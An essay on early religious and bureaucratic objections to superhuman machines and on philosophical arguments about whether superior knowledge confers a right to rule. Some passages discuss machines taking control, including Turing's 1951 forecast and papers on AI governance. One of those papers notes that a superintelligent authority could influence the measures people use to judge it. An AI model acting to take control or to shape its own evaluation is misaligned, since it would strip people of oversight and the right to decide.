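# Religious and bureaucratic objections to superhuman machines, and the fear of a reduced role for human authority

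## What the two objections say and who recorded them

From the late 1940s, when the first electronic computers came into use, a number of scientists and writers expected people to build machines cleverer than themselves. They expected religious people to object that a machine which knows more than any human leaves little room for God or for human judgment. They also expected objections from officials, who would fear losing their ability to keep society in order. Most early descriptions of these objections come from people who wanted the machines, which affects how reliable the descriptions are.

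A superhuman machine is one that knows more or reasons better than any human about the matters under discussion. It need not be conscious or have a body. It may be only an oracle, a machine that answers people's questions but does not act itself.

A believer may object on religious grounds to building superhuman machines, because they believe that creating minds is God's work. They may also object to using them, because they expect people to turn to the machines instead of scripture, clergy or conscience. A believer who makes this second objection is defending divine authority, which is the claim of God, or of those who speak for God, to be believed and obeyed.

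The bureaucratic objection, which officials hold or others attribute to them, is that superhuman machines would dissolve the order officials administer. Officials regiment people's lives through fixed rules, ranks, schedules and records. Much of this regimentation depends on work, because people with jobs keep hours, hold grades and file returns. If machines did the work, much of the regimentation might lapse, and officials would face an unregimented society.

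Both objections are about authority, which can be epistemic or practical. Epistemic authority is a claim to be believed because one knows better, while practical authority is a claim to be obeyed because one has the right to decide. A doctor may have epistemic authority about a diagnosis but no right to order the patient into surgery.

### Electronic brains and cybernetics

The discussion began with machines that did arithmetic. American engineers built ENIAC, one of the first electronic computers, to speed up ballistic calculations in the Second World War. The press preferred a more exciting description. On 31 October 1946 Lord Mountbatten told the British Institution of Radio Engineers about a coming "revolution of the mind" and about machines that would play chess, and the next day *The Times* carried the phrase "electronic brain". A week later the mathematician Douglas Hartree attacked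 the phrase in a letter to the paper, arguing that a computer can do only what its users instruct it to. The comparison with brains persisted, and in 1949 the American computing pioneer Edmund Berkeley called a popular book on computers *Giant Brains*.

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, defined cybernetics as the study of control and communication in machines and living beings. He took the name from the Greek for "steersman". Hong (2004) explains in *Man and Machine in the 1960s* that cybernetics made no essential distinction between a person's intentional movement and a torpedo following its target, because feedback of information controls both. By Hong's figures, American manufacturers had seven general-purpose digital computers in 1951 and about 7,500 ten years later.

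Some researchers drew large conclusions from these beginnings. The British statistician I. J. Good wrote in 1959 that a good enough machine could design a better one, that an "explosion" would follow, and that people would then no longer need to work. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (lukeprog, 2012) reprints the passage in a timeline of such ideas. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) guessed that this would happen in 1978. He expected the machines, which he called "futuristic oracles", to make useful political and economic suggestions, and he thought there should eventually be only one, under the control of the United Nations. He wrote that people would at last have an effective *deus ex machina*, the god lowered onto the stage to settle the plot in ancient plays, if the machine's suggestions were sensible and its makers housed it in boxes impressive enough to give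 it status. Good was half joking, but a religious objector could have made the same remark seriously.

Others in the field thought people would stay ahead of machines. Arthur Samuel, an IBM researcher whose checkers program consistently beat him, held that a machine cannot do anything clever until someone has shown it how to proceed, so human understanding must always grow first. Burck (1964), in *Will the computer outwit man?*, a long article for the business magazine *Fortune*, contrasted Samuel's view with that of Marvin Minsky of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who predicted that computers would in many ways be smarter than people within thirty years.

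### Thinking and jobs

Two more prominent debates accompanied the objections. One was about whether machines can think at all. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Turing had proposed replacing that question with a test of whether a machine can answer questions over a teleprinter so well that the questioner takes it for a person. In their 1966 book *Intelligence in the Universe*, Roger MacGowan and Frederick Ordway asserted "without reservation" that a general-purpose computer can think, provided only that the definition of thinking is explicit.

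Religious writers who joined this debate were not necessarily making the religious objection. *Man Is No Univac!*, published in Christianity Today in 1962, was written by a believer speaking for believers. (Univac was the best-known American computer of the day.) The essay accepts cybernetics as research and calls the comparison of brains with calculating machines a legitimate scientific enquiry. It objects to the conclusion that man is merely a machine, which contradicts the Christian teaching that God made man in the divine image. It argues that a chess machine does not know it is playing chess, and that every machine depends on a human agent for its existence and continuance. Nothing in the essay suggests a fear that machines will know more than people or come to rule them, and its calm tone seems to come from the author's confidence that they will not.

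Someone could accept all of this and still hold the religious objection, because a machine that understands nothing might give better answers than any human adviser, and people might follow them. Someone could also believe that machines think and see no threat to God in that.

The other debate was about employment. In the preface to *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964), Wiener wrote that unemployment caused by automation was "no longer conjectural". According to Hong, optimists answered that automation would raise productivity and free workers from drudgery. Burck separated the fear of mass unemployment, which he thought exaggerated, from two other fears. One was that computers would push most people into a humiliatingly inferior role. The other was that people would be beguiled into abdication, handing over decisions, including moral and social ones, that they could and should make themselves. Only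 these two fears are close to the two objections.

Burck then wrote that if computers ever surpass human brainpower, the fear of abdication becomes academic, because the machine's judgments will be superior too. This argument is questionable, because a believer or an official might accept that the machine judges better and still deny that better judgment settles who should decide.

Employment is relevant to the bureaucratic objection in one respect, since ending work is the most likely way to end regimentation. In Playboy's *The Mind of the Machine* (1968), the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke looked forward to social systems built on "full unemployment", with a basic income from birth and no special merit attached to work. Such an income would largely answer the complaint of a worker who has lost a wage, but it would not reassure an official who fears a population with no fixed working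 hours, and might well make that fear worse.

### Turing's forecast of opposition

Alan Turing, the British mathematician whose 1936 paper had laid the theoretical ground for the computer, made the best-known early prediction of resistance at the end of a radio talk, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (Turing, 1951). He gave it on *The '51 Society*, a BBC Home Service programme produced in Manchester, in which a panel discussed a guest's talk. Turing argued against the common claim that "You cannot make a machine to think for you." Most of the talk is about how a machine might learn from experience, much as a child does under a teacher.

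In the closing paragraph, Turing assumed for the sake of argument that intelligent machines were possible and considered the consequences of building them. He expected great opposition unless religious toleration had advanced greatly since the days of Galileo, whom the Roman Inquisition condemned in 1633 for holding that the Earth moves. He also expected great opposition from intellectuals afraid of losing their jobs, but thought they were probably mistaken, because they would have plenty to do in trying to understand what the machines were trying to say. He thought the machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers". They would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to one another, so people should expect them to take control at some stage, as in Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon*.

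The comparison with Galileo is loaded because it casts the religious objector as a persecutor and the builder of machines as a man with a true theory. Galileo's judges condemned a claim about how the heavens move, but an objector to superhuman machines may oppose building them because the theory is true. Turing also cited no church or clergyman who had actually objected, and offered only a conditional forecast of objections.

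He did not mention officials either. The intellectuals come closest, as people with a position to lose, but he described them as afraid of losing their jobs. He answered that fear, but a few sentences later in the broadcast he accepted the larger fear, about the place of human authority, as sound and did not reply to it.

### Objections at second hand

By 1960 people's attitudes to such machines had become a topic of their own. Paul Armer of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation in California, wrote a paper called *Attitudes toward Intelligent Machines*, dated 30 September 1960, and the trade magazine *Datamation* published an article by Armer under the same title in March 1963. Ptak (2011) reproduces a bibliography that lists both, taken from a paper by Howard Campaigne of the US National Security Agency.

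Accounts of the objectors are easier to find than their own words. Often an advocate of machine intelligence states the objection and then attributes a motive to the objector. In a 1948 report, Turing listed reasons people gave for rejecting machine intelligence. One was a religious belief that building such machines is "a sort of Promethean irreverence", after the figure in Greek myth who stole fire from the gods. He called this objection purely emotional and said it did not really need refuting. His 1950 paper gave, in his own words, a separate "theological objection", that thinking belongs to the immortal soul. His friend Robin Gandy later said that Turing had intended the 1950 paper less as a contribution to philosophy than "as propaganda". In the Playboy essay, Clarke wrote that some people would never accept artificial intelligence "for obvious psychological reasons", but he did not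 say what the reasons were.

Describing an objection as a feeling does not answer it, even if the advocate is right about the opponent's motives. Advocates also had feelings about such machines. In the paper that Ptak reproduces in part, Campaigne wrote that if a thinking machine can be built then it must be, as "a matter of self-respect", and compared the task to climbing Everest.

Objectors sometimes spoke for themselves, and what they said rarely matches the summaries. In June 1949 the Manchester neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson gave a lecture against the idea of thinking machines. He warned that likening human thought to a machine's supports harmful political dogmas and "erodes religious beliefs that have been mainstays of social conduct". Turing told *The Times* that he saw no reason why a machine should not eventually compete with the human intellect on equal terms. Dom Illtyd Trethowan,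 a Benedictine monk, then wrote to the paper urging responsible scientists to dissociate themselves from Turing's programme. Worried that the government might be too receptive to Turing's opinions, Trethowan invited readers who regarded human beings as free persons to ask how far "the rulers of our country" shared them, or might come to share them.

Jefferson mentioned religion and social order in the same sentence, but he was a surgeon worried about a doctrine, and he did not argue that officials would lose control of society. Writers of the period usually recorded the religious and bureaucratic objections separately, and the bureaucratic one is much harder to find. In a 1947 lecture, Turing predicted that the "masters" who planned a computer's work might refuse to let the machine replace them, and would surround their work with mystery. He was accusing them of protecting their positions,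 but they were mathematicians and programmers, not government officials. C. Maxwell Cade did write about political leaders, in a 1966 passage that lukeprog quotes. Cade expected them to see that a superhuman machine would take over control of the nation, and to build one anyway because they feared a rival that had already handed its affairs to "mechanical ministers".

None of these texts includes an official's own words. This is weaker evidence than it seems that officials did not fear losing control of the public, because an official with that fear would have had little reason to say so publicly. Believers, by contrast, preach and publish their objections.

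## From knowing more to having the right to rule

Believers who fear that machines will displace God and officials who fear that machines will displace the office have an argument in common, although hardly any of them wrote it out. It has two premises and two conclusions:

1. Authority rests on knowing better.
2. Superhuman machines will know better than any human.
3. So people ought to defer to the machines.
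4. So human authority, including that of priests and officials, lapses.

The objectors dislike the conclusion of this argument, and many fear that the public will accept it. Some writers on computers accepted part of the argument, as Burck did in dismissing the fear of abdication. Someone who accepts every step can protect human authority only by preventing anyone from building the machines, but someone who rejects a step can let them exist, and even consult them, without giving up the right to decide.

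### Believing and obeying

People can defer to a machine's epistemic authority by believing it, or to its practical authority by obeying it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004), most theorists hold that a practical authority's directive binds because of who issued it, not what it requires. If a legislature with authority over the roads sets a speed limit of 55 miles an hour, drivers have a duty to keep to it even if 60 would be just as safe.

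If deferring means believing, the argument works as far as line 3. Someone with good evidence that a machine reads X-rays better than any radiologist should normally believe its reading. But line 4 does not follow, because the patient still decides about treatment. If deferring means obeying, line 4 follows more easily, but then the first premise has to mean that knowing better gives a right to command, which is much harder to defend.

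Some people could still lose standing only because others believe a machine. A priest loses some when parishioners who came for answers believe the machine instead, and so does an official whose standing rests on specialist knowledge. The sociologist Max Weber thought much of officials' power rested on such knowledge.

The word "lapses" is also ambiguous. The encyclopedia distinguishes a moral right to rule from de facto authority, which a state has when people generally obey it. Many of them obey because they think the state has that right. An official can lose de facto authority to a machine if enough people believe a bad argument. Refuting the argument would show that people need not hand over their decisions, but would not stop them from doing so.

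### Plato's pilot

The best-known case for rule by those who know comes from Plato's dialogue *The Republic*, written in the fourth century BC, which compares a city to a ship. The captain is taller and stronger than the crew, but he is a little deaf, has poor sight and knows little about navigation. The sailors quarrel over who should steer, and each claims the right to do it though none has learned how. They would call a true pilot a star-gazer and a good-for-nothing. Plato holds that the pilot should steer whether others like it or not. A few lines later, *The Republic* argues that just as the sick must go to the physician, people who want governing should go to whoever is able to govern, and a good ruler should not have to beg for subjects.

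This is the plainest form of the first premise, and it is convincing about seamanship but less so about politics. A pilot knows how to reach a port, but someone else normally chooses it. A citizen could admit that the pilot steers better than anyone aboard and still want a say in where the ship goes.

Bartlett (2016), in *The Case for Government by Artificial Intelligence*, updates Plato's complaint. He writes that most people can hold only five to nine unrelated items in mind at once, while a government has to weigh the circumstances of nearly 200 countries. The United States tests the competence of bus drivers, pilots and doctors, but not of its president. Bartlett adds psychological limits, including vested interests, poorly controlled emotion and the pleasure of belonging to a political side. He thinks machines would be free of all these limits, and he notes that people have already given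 machines control in aircraft and financial markets with little protest.

Most of this supports the second premise, that machines will know better. Bartlett offers much less support for the first. He deliberately sets aside the debate over what good government is, and asks only that it be intelligent, reasonable, efficient and effective. That list doesn't help people who disagree about what a government should be efficient at, and much of politics consists of such disagreements.

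### Raz's test for authority

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz argues that knowing more can justify authority, but only on some matters. Under his normal justification thesis, one person has authority over another if the second would do better at what she already has reason to do by treating the first person's directives as binding than by working out her reasons for herself. Raz adds that directives should reflect the reasons people already have, and that a directive replaces those reasons rather than being weighed alongside them. His independence condition limits authority to matters on which getting the right answer is more important than deciding for oneself.

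Placani (2021), in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, describes a yacht club whose board bans inflatable water toys from the marina. A member wants the club to run well, and the board is better placed to judge what that requires. She therefore does better by following the rule than by deciding each time for herself, and the rule replaces her own view of water toys. But if she cared so much about the toys that deciding for herself was an important exercise of her autonomy, the board might have no authority over her on that point.

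Raz's thesis supports a restricted version of the first premise. A machine that worked out people's fair share of tax better than they could would, on this account, have some authority over what they pay. But that authority would cover only the people who do better by following the machine, and only the matters on which they do. Raz doubts for the same reason that states have the sweeping authority they claim over everyone on every subject. The Stanford Encyclopedia illustrates the independence condition with a team of government psychologists who could direct a man towards better friendships than he would choose himself, though it might still be better for him to choose. A believer would probably say the same about faith and conscience.

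Critics have argued that the thesis makes authority too easy to acquire. Stephen Darwall's example is a financial adviser whose client would do better by following every instruction. The client would be unwise to ignore the adviser, but the adviser has no standing to demand obedience. Raz answered that someone can have the power to impose duties without having a right to obedience. He could also say that the adviser only makes recommendations to people who want to be richer. An oracle is in much the same position, since a person who disregards its good advice may be foolish but has not wronged the oracle.

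Thomas Christiano imagines George, who opposes the Nazis but agrees to run their chemical weapons factory because he knows he will run it worse than anyone else they could find. George best serves his own purposes by following their orders, so Raz's thesis seems to give the Nazis authority over him. The case suggests that authority requires a minimally just relationship as well as good results for the person who obeys. *Legitimacy, Democracy, and Razian Authority* also argues that Raz's thesis does not capture what makes a democratic government legitimate.

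Raz also requires that people be able to know whether an authority meets his conditions. Placani doubts that they can do this reliably even with human authorities, partly because they have no common scale for weighing a better outcome against the value of deciding for themselves. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) considers a superintelligent authority, whose record people would have to compare with what would have happened without it. The machine's own interventions would make that comparison extremely difficult, and it could also foresee and influence the measures by which people judged it. Central banks change the economy too, but legislators with economists on their staff can see whether inflation met its target. Under Raz's thesis, a machine would have authority because people do better by obeying it, but the more its abilities exceed theirs, the harder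 it is for them to confirm that they do.

### "What makes you boss?"

David Estlund, an American political philosopher, rejects the first premise and calls the step from expertise to authority the "expert/boss fallacy". In Estlund (2009), *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, he grants that political questions have better and worse answers and that some people know them better than others. He still asks the expert, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" In his view, Plato's physician analogy does not justify rule by experts, because a doctor's right to treat a patient comes mainly from the patient's consent.

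Estlund's main argument uses religion. Suppose that one religion is true and has consequences for politics. If those who know should rule, then followers of the true religion should rule everyone, including people who sincerely doubt it. Anyone who holds that experts should rule must accept this even if their own religion turns out to be false. Estlund thinks the experts have no claim to rule if the doubters don't recognise them as experts, but he does not count every doubt. He gives no weight to the objections of people who believe their race should rule others, and he calls the points of view that do count "qualified". Some mistaken views are qualified, so even if the pope had direct access to God's will, it would not follow that a state could coerce atheists on the basis of Catholic doctrine.

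A believer can use this argument against a machine, but it applies equally to clergy who want political power. In Cato Unbound (2006), an online magazine of the libertarian Cato Institute, Estlund wrote that "because I know best" would no more justify rule by economists than rule by his mother or the Pope. He added in *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (2006), in the same magazine, that he need not himself doubt who the experts are, because it is enough that a reasonable citizen could.

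The economist Bryan Caplan replied in Cato Unbound's *The Bossy Majority* (2006) that majorities boss people around too. He argued that when a panel of economists stops voters from imposing a tariff, it mostly stops the majority from bossing consumers around. If it is arrogant to give orders because one knows better, he reasoned, it must be more arrogant to give them without knowing better. The reply shows that Estlund needs to explain why anyone should obey voters, or the officials whom elected governments appoint, though it does not show that economists should rule.

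Estlund starts from juries. A jailer should not free a convicted prisoner because he privately thinks the jury was wrong, and a vigilante should not punish someone a jury has acquitted. The verdict binds them even when it is mistaken, because a trial tends to get the answer right through a procedure that all qualified points of view can accept. People who had no courts would be wrong to refuse consent to such a system, and Estlund argues that wrongly refusing would leave them as bound as if they had agreed. He thinks democracy has authority for similar reasons. It must be more accurate than a coin toss, which would be just as fair and much cheaper, but it need not be the most accurate method.

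If every qualified point of view could accept that a machine was accurate, perhaps after years of public testing, Estlund's objection about disputed experts would lose much of its force. Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Estlund on Epistocracy* (2012), argues that Estlund also fails to block some other forms of epistocracy, or rule by those who know. He offers a more modest reason to doubt that expertise brings authority. The available options may depend on who is choosing, so less expert people might make an imperfect choice from a better set.

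In *Authority and Expertise*, Viehoff (2016) keeps Estlund's conclusion but argues for it differently. He argues that expertise can create a duty to obey, as when a passenger has a heart attack on a plane and a doctor on board cannot carry out the treatment but can tell another passenger how. That passenger has a duty to help and should do what the doctor says. The doctor's authority makes up for the helper's ignorance, so it works only if the helper can recognise a doctor more reliably than he can work out the treatment. Political authority also requires that most citizens recognise the same expert.

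Viehoff thinks this almost never happens in politics, because political decisions involve moral judgments. People who cannot make shoes can still tell whether a pair fits, but they can judge someone's record on moral questions only by their own moral views, so those who disagree will choose different experts. Citizens might all obey one expert for some unrelated reason, such as custom, but Viehoff thinks such a policy is very unlikely to be worth adopting. Under his argument, machines could have considerable authority in medicine or engineering, where people can check results, but very little where citizens disagree about what counts as a good result.

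### Rule by algorithm

Philosophers have recently asked whether arguments about human experts still hold when the expert is a machine. Rost argues that theories of government assume, without stating it, that rulers and ruled have minds of roughly the same kind. Rost tests this by imagining a superintelligent machine that at least tries to do its job, under a limited mandate that human institutions can suspend and must periodically renew. The machine still fails four of six tests of good government. Better institutions might fix two of the failures, which concern keeping the machine within its mandate and surviving its breakdown.

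The other two objections are harder to answer. Citizens could not assess the machine's reasons, and the machine would dominate them in the philosopher Philip Pettit's sense. Pettit holds that people are unfree if someone has unchecked power to interfere with them, even if that person is benevolent and never uses it.

Rost separates reasoning that people cannot see from reasoning that they could not follow even if they saw all of it. COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates whether defendants will reoffend, is an example of the first kind, because its maker kept its workings secret. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled that judges could consult COMPAS when sentencing, with warnings about its limits, but could not let it determine the sentence. Judges could follow that rule because they could form their own view of a defendant, and researchers found that untrained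 volunteers with very little information predicted reoffending as well as the program did. The case therefore offers little guidance on a machine that no judge could match.

Rost expects that people will be unable to follow a superintelligent machine's reasoning, because a machine confined to human ways of thinking would lose its advantage. This is not always true. People can sometimes check a proof they could not have found themselves, but political decisions seldom come with anything as easy to check.

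*Toward AI That Understands Self and Others* (2026) traces the first premise from Plato through Jeremy Bentham's proposal to calculate happiness to the central planners whom the economist Friedrich Hayek criticised. All of them assumed that whoever sees more governs better. The paper accepts that machines sometimes see more than people do, but argues that detecting problems does not give them the right to choose among responses. It adds that training makes a machine better at noticing some things and worse at noticing others, and that if the public cannot audit its judgments, the power to correct them passes to its developers and operators. In that case line 4 of the argument is wrong, because human authority moves to a small number of people rather than lapsing.

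An experiment in *Legitimacy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Engel, 2026) shows that knowing more can leave moral choices unsettled. Engel gave four language models three versions of the trolley problem, in which one person must die to save five. When saving the five meant pulling a lever, all four models chose to do it more often than human participants did. When it meant pushing someone off a bridge, or giving up a patient who would otherwise survive, Claude seldom chose to do it and the other three often did. Developers train such models on similar data, so the models have much the same facts available, yet their choices differed. Someone who resolved to obey the best-informed adviser would still have to choose among them. The dilemmas are artificial, but real policies also trade some people's interests against others'.

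Other writers focus on the relationship between rulers and ruled. According to *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (2026), a technically flawless system of government is still illegitimate if the people running it cannot justify their authority to the public, answer for its use and accept correction. The paper calls the result "authoritarian efficiency".

Mei and Broyde (2025), in *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power*, draw on early modern Reformed Protestant thought, in which legitimate power comes from a covenant and people may lawfully resist a ruler who breaks it. They regard using algorithms to allocate welfare or determine legal status as an act of rule, which needs authorisation from the governed however much the machine knows. They also want individuals to have a constitutional right to resist systems that impose an orthodoxy or intrude on conscience.

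*AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) argues that even an AI that only gives advice might come to rule. People normally authorise their leaders conditionally and can withdraw their support. If they believed an adviser was superintelligent, nobody would feel qualified to resist its judgment, and the authorisation would become unconditional. The paper supports letting citizens use AI summaries of public opinion to understand themselves better, but not making the results binding.

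Donahue (2025), in *AI rule and a fundamental objection to epistocracy*, supposes that the machine makes correct decisions more often than any humans, alone or together, and argues that the most popular objections to epistocracy then fail. One familiar objection to rule by knowledgeable voters is that they may share other traits that distort their judgment. Philosophers dispute this objection even when it is applied to human experts. Gibbons, in *Are There Demographic Objections to Democracy?*, argues that the same reasoning would count against democracy, and Brennan's *Does the Demographic Objection to Epistocracy Succeed?* finds it much weaker than it seems. Donahue's own objection is that under AI rule a people would have too little chance to build a shared record of moral achievement. A nation that ended an injustice only because a machine ordered it to would have less to be proud of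 than one that reached the same decision through its own debate. This objection would hold however much the machine improved, but accepting it means accepting some worse decisions so that people can make them themselves.

Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, complain that research on automated decisions focuses on whether they are fair and neglects why the people in control are entitled to make them. Public acceptance does not establish that entitlement either. Innerarity (2023), in *The epistemic impossibility of an artificial intelligence take-over of democracy*, disputes the premise that better data and faster computers would enable machines to know better in the properly political part of politics. If he is right, elected politicians are safer from replacement by machines than tax inspectors are, because much of a tax inspector's work has correct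 answers that a machine could reach more often.

### When human review makes things worse

A hypothetical example shows what happens to human authority when accuracy is the only argument for it. Suppose an office decides 1,000 applications for a benefit. An official working alone gets 200 wrong, and a machine gets 50 wrong. The office lets the machine decide but has a human reviewer check every case.

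The reviewer corrects 30 of the machine's 50 errors, leaving 20. The reviewer also wrongly overrides 4% of the machine's 950 right answers, which adds 38 errors. The office ends up with 58 errors, far fewer than the official made alone but eight more than the machine would have made without review.

Review improves accuracy only if the reviewer wrongly overrides fewer than 30 of the 950 right answers, or about 3.2%. In general, if the machine errs in *e* of *N* cases, and the reviewer corrects a share *c* of the errors and wrongly overrides a share *w* of the right answers, review reduces errors only when *w*(*N* − *e*) is less than *ce*. This means that more than half of the overrides must be right, and here only 30 of 68 are.

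The limit tightens as machines improve. The table assumes that the reviewer always catches 60% of the errors.

| Machine's errors in 1,000 cases | Errors the reviewer corrects | Wrongful overrides at which review stops helping |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 120 | 15% of 800 right answers |
| 50 | 30 | 3.2% of 950 right answers |
| 10 | 6 | 0.6% of 990 right answers |

The count treats all errors as equally bad. If each error the reviewer corrected was more than 38/30, or about 1.27, times as harmful as each error the reviewer introduced, review would reduce total harm even though it added errors. A reviewer might also do better by intervening only when an applicant has given them information the machine lacked. But a defence of human authority that relies on such adjustments weakens as the machine improves. Where machines are more accurate, people who want humans to keep the final decision may need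 other arguments.

Consent is one such ground. John Locke held that nobody is naturally subject to another's commands, so a ruler needs the agreement of the ruled. Few citizens have expressly consented, and David Hume denied that merely staying in a country counts as consent. He compared those who stay to a man carried aboard a ship against his will, who can leave only by jumping into the sea. Requiring consent also protects the public better than it protects officials, because the public might consent to rule by the machine.

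Another is accountability. Legislators can question and replace the head of a central bank, and Rost points out that there is no equivalent to replacing a person when the decision-maker is a machine. In the example, though, keeping an accountable reviewer leads to eight extra errors, and the applicants who suffer them may reasonably ask why accountability justifies that harm.

People might also claim the right to set the goals. Someone has to decide what the benefit is for and who deserves it before anyone can count errors. Applying those decisions more accurately than an official does not give a machine the right to make them. How much people value this right for its own sake is uncertain.

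Engel describes a laboratory experiment in which participants, mostly students, earned money at a tedious task and were supposed to pay 30% of it in tax, which went to organisations on a list. They could pay for a say in which organisations received it. The more influence they could have, the more they paid for it and the more honestly they paid the tax. But most also believed, correctly, that they would find the other participants' choices acceptable. Engel concluded that they wanted influence mainly to get the money where they wanted it to go. If people feel the same about government, many might give up their say to a machine that reliably gave them the results they wanted.

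## The religious objection: making minds and consulting them

Some people would let a machine make a decision if it reliably gave them the results they wanted, but not if they thought the decision belonged to God. Their objection combines three arguments. The first is that machines cannot think, because only God gives souls. The second is that people who make minds usurp the work of the Creator. The third is that people will consult and obey a nearly all-knowing and all-powerful machine instead of God. Only the third argument depends on the machine being superhuman, and it is the hardest to answer.

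### Whether only God gives souls

According to the theological objection in Turing's 1950 paper, thinking belongs to the immortal soul, and God has given souls to men and women but not to animals or machines, so no animal or machine can think. Turing accepted none of this, but he tried to answer it in theological terms.

Turing thought the religious objection seriously restricted God's omnipotence. He accepted that God cannot make one equal to two, but argued that believers should allow that God could give an elephant a soul, presumably along with a mutation that gave it a brain good enough to serve that soul. He thought the same was true of machines. People find this harder to accept, but Turing thought this meant only that they considered God less likely to give a machine a soul. He compared engineers to parents, who do not usurp God's power by having children, and said that both provide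 "mansions for the souls that He creates".

This is a good answer to someone who says that God could not give a machine a soul. But the objection as Turing stated it is only that God has not done so, and a believer can accept that God has this power without supposing that God has used it. *The Turing Test*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the objection a firmer basis by combining two beliefs: that thinking happens in a non-material substance, and that God alone decides which bodies to join it to. Even then, a God who joins souls to human bodies could join them to computers, or to rocks, and there is little evidence that God is against doing so and none that God is for it. The believer therefore has no particular reason to expect a machine to think, but also no proof that it can't.

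Some people who work on artificial intelligence take the objection more seriously than Turing did. Bringsjord (2010), in *God, souls, and Turing*, defends it and concludes that Turing's reply fails. LaChat rejects it in *Artificial Intelligence and Ethics* (1986), although he taught at a Methodist seminary. He had helped to teach a course on minds and machines in which most students at first flatly denied that a machine could be a person. In debate, the firmest denials turned out to rest on a belief in souls that do not depend on the brain. LaChat thought there was no evidence of thought without a brain, and his students came to hold the milder view that making such a machine was probably too complicated.

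A believer could also ask how anyone would know that a machine had received a soul, since Turing's test examines only its answers. The Christian Research Institute's *Digital Souls* objects that we have introspection as well as behaviour as evidence that other people are conscious. Each of us knows from the inside that one human being is conscious, and can more safely infer the same of other humans than of a computer. This is a reasonable ground for doubt, but it does not depend on religious belief.

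Turing also asked how Christians regard "the Moslem view that women have no souls", to show how arbitrary such doctrines look to outsiders. He gave no source for this view, and the Qur'an promises believing women the same forgiveness and reward as believing men.

The next objection on Turing's list, which he called "heads in the sand", was that thinking machines would have dreadful consequences, so we should hope they are impossible. He wrote that people like to believe they are superior to the rest of creation, and would like best to be necessarily superior, because then they could never lose their "commanding position". He thought this feeling explained much of the appeal of the theological argument about souls, and expected it to be strong among intellectuals, who value thinking more than other people do. He did not think the objection needed refuting, and suggested that those who held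 it might look for consolation in the transmigration of souls.

Turing dismissed the feared consequences too quickly. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, the fear that machines will replace or dominate us is no evidence that they cannot think, but it might be a reason not to build them. A year later, Turing told radio listeners to expect machines to take control.

### Making minds and the golem

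If only God can make a thinking being, engineers cannot usurp that power. A believer who still accuses them of usurping it has to mean that the attempt is presumptuous even though it will fail. The accusation is more serious if the attempt might succeed.

LaChat explains why Jews and Christians might condemn building an artificial person. They believe that God made human beings in his own image, and that the greatest sin is pride, which usually takes the form of trying to be God. The builder seems to take the Creator's place. LaChat borrows a contrast from Pamela McCorduck's history of artificial intelligence, *Machines Who Think* (1979). McCorduck called fear of such projects "Hebraic", after the commandment against graven images, and fascination with them "Hellenic". *Frankenstein* and Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, in which artificial workers wipe out almost all of humanity, belong on the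 Hebraic side.

The contrast describes two moods well but is poor history. The best-known Jewish story about an artificial man is about the golem, a clay figure brought to life by a rabbi. Monoskop, an online archive, describes the golem as an embryo Adam, shapeless and not fully created. The Talmud, a collection of early rabbinic law and argument, has an older story. Rava, a teacher in fourth-century Babylonia, says that the righteous could create a world if they wished. He then makes a man and sends him to Rabbi Zeira, who speaks to the man, gets no answer and tells him to return to his dust. The man has failed a conversation test, but nobody accuses Rava of blasphemy.

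LaChat also calls the enthusiasts "Promethean," but Zeus chained Prometheus to a rock for stealing fire, and Turing had already used the word for the impiety that believers complained of.

Wiener, in *God and Golem, Inc.*, ends by calling the machine the modern counterpart of the golem of Prague. He wrote from outside any church, and he wanted to know what making something in one's own image involves. A statue is a pictorial image, which only looks like the original. An operative image does what the original does, whatever it looks like. He argued that a machine can produce an operative image of another machine, and he described one way to do it:

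1. Feed the same random electrical noise into the unknown machine and into a set of standard components whose workings are known.
2. For each component, multiply its output by the unknown machine's output, and average the product over time.
3. Use each average as the setting for that component, and add the components' outputs together.

If *F* is the unknown machine's output and *f*₁, *f*₂ and so on are the components' outputs, the copy is the sum of the terms *c*ᵢ*f*ᵢ, where *c*ᵢ is the average of *F* times *f*ᵢ. This works because Wiener chose components whose outputs average to zero when multiplied in pairs, so each measures a different part of the machine's behaviour. Random noise will eventually resemble any signal, so a copy that responds correctly to noise should respond correctly to anything. Equipment could adjust the settings without human help. Small errors in copying would pass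 to later copies, allowing a kind of evolution.

Wiener warned readers not to take this as a complete model of divine creation. He wanted to show that making things in one's own image is not limited to God and living creatures. He admitted that people would find this disturbing, as they had found Darwin's theory, and added that being compared to a machine offends our pride more than being compared to an ape.

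How much building a machine that reasons should disturb a believer depends on what the image of God is. Dorobantu (2022) explains in *Artificial Intelligence as a Testing Ground for Key Theological Questions* that for centuries theologians identified the image with the intellect. On that view, such a machine has something of the image. But many theologians now identify it with a relationship to God or with the task of caring for creation, and building a machine that reasons does not copy either of these.

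Two theologians who also trained in computer science have reached opposite conclusions about building intelligent machines. Anne Foerst regards it as an expression of the creativity people have because they are made in God's image. Noreen Herzfeld thinks people build these machines to replace their lost relationship with God, and that the attempt will fail because a machine cannot have an authentic relationship with anyone.

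LaChat also makes an argument that does not depend on belief in God. He takes "Don't play God" as a warning against acts that may be irreversible or harm others. In his view, making an artificial person is an experiment on that person. Since the Nazi atrocities, codes of medical ethics have put the subject's welfare ahead of the benefit to society. The experiment could not count as treatment, because there is no patient until it succeeds. Parents also take risks with people who do not exist yet, but humanity needs children to survive, and long experience has taught parents how to protect them before birth. Neither is true of artificial persons. LaChat compares the complaint of Frankenstein's creature, that he should never have been made, to a lawsuit for wrongful birth. He concludes that the experiment is immoral on the face of it, though it might be legitimate if the makers could guarantee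 a sound birth and full human rights.

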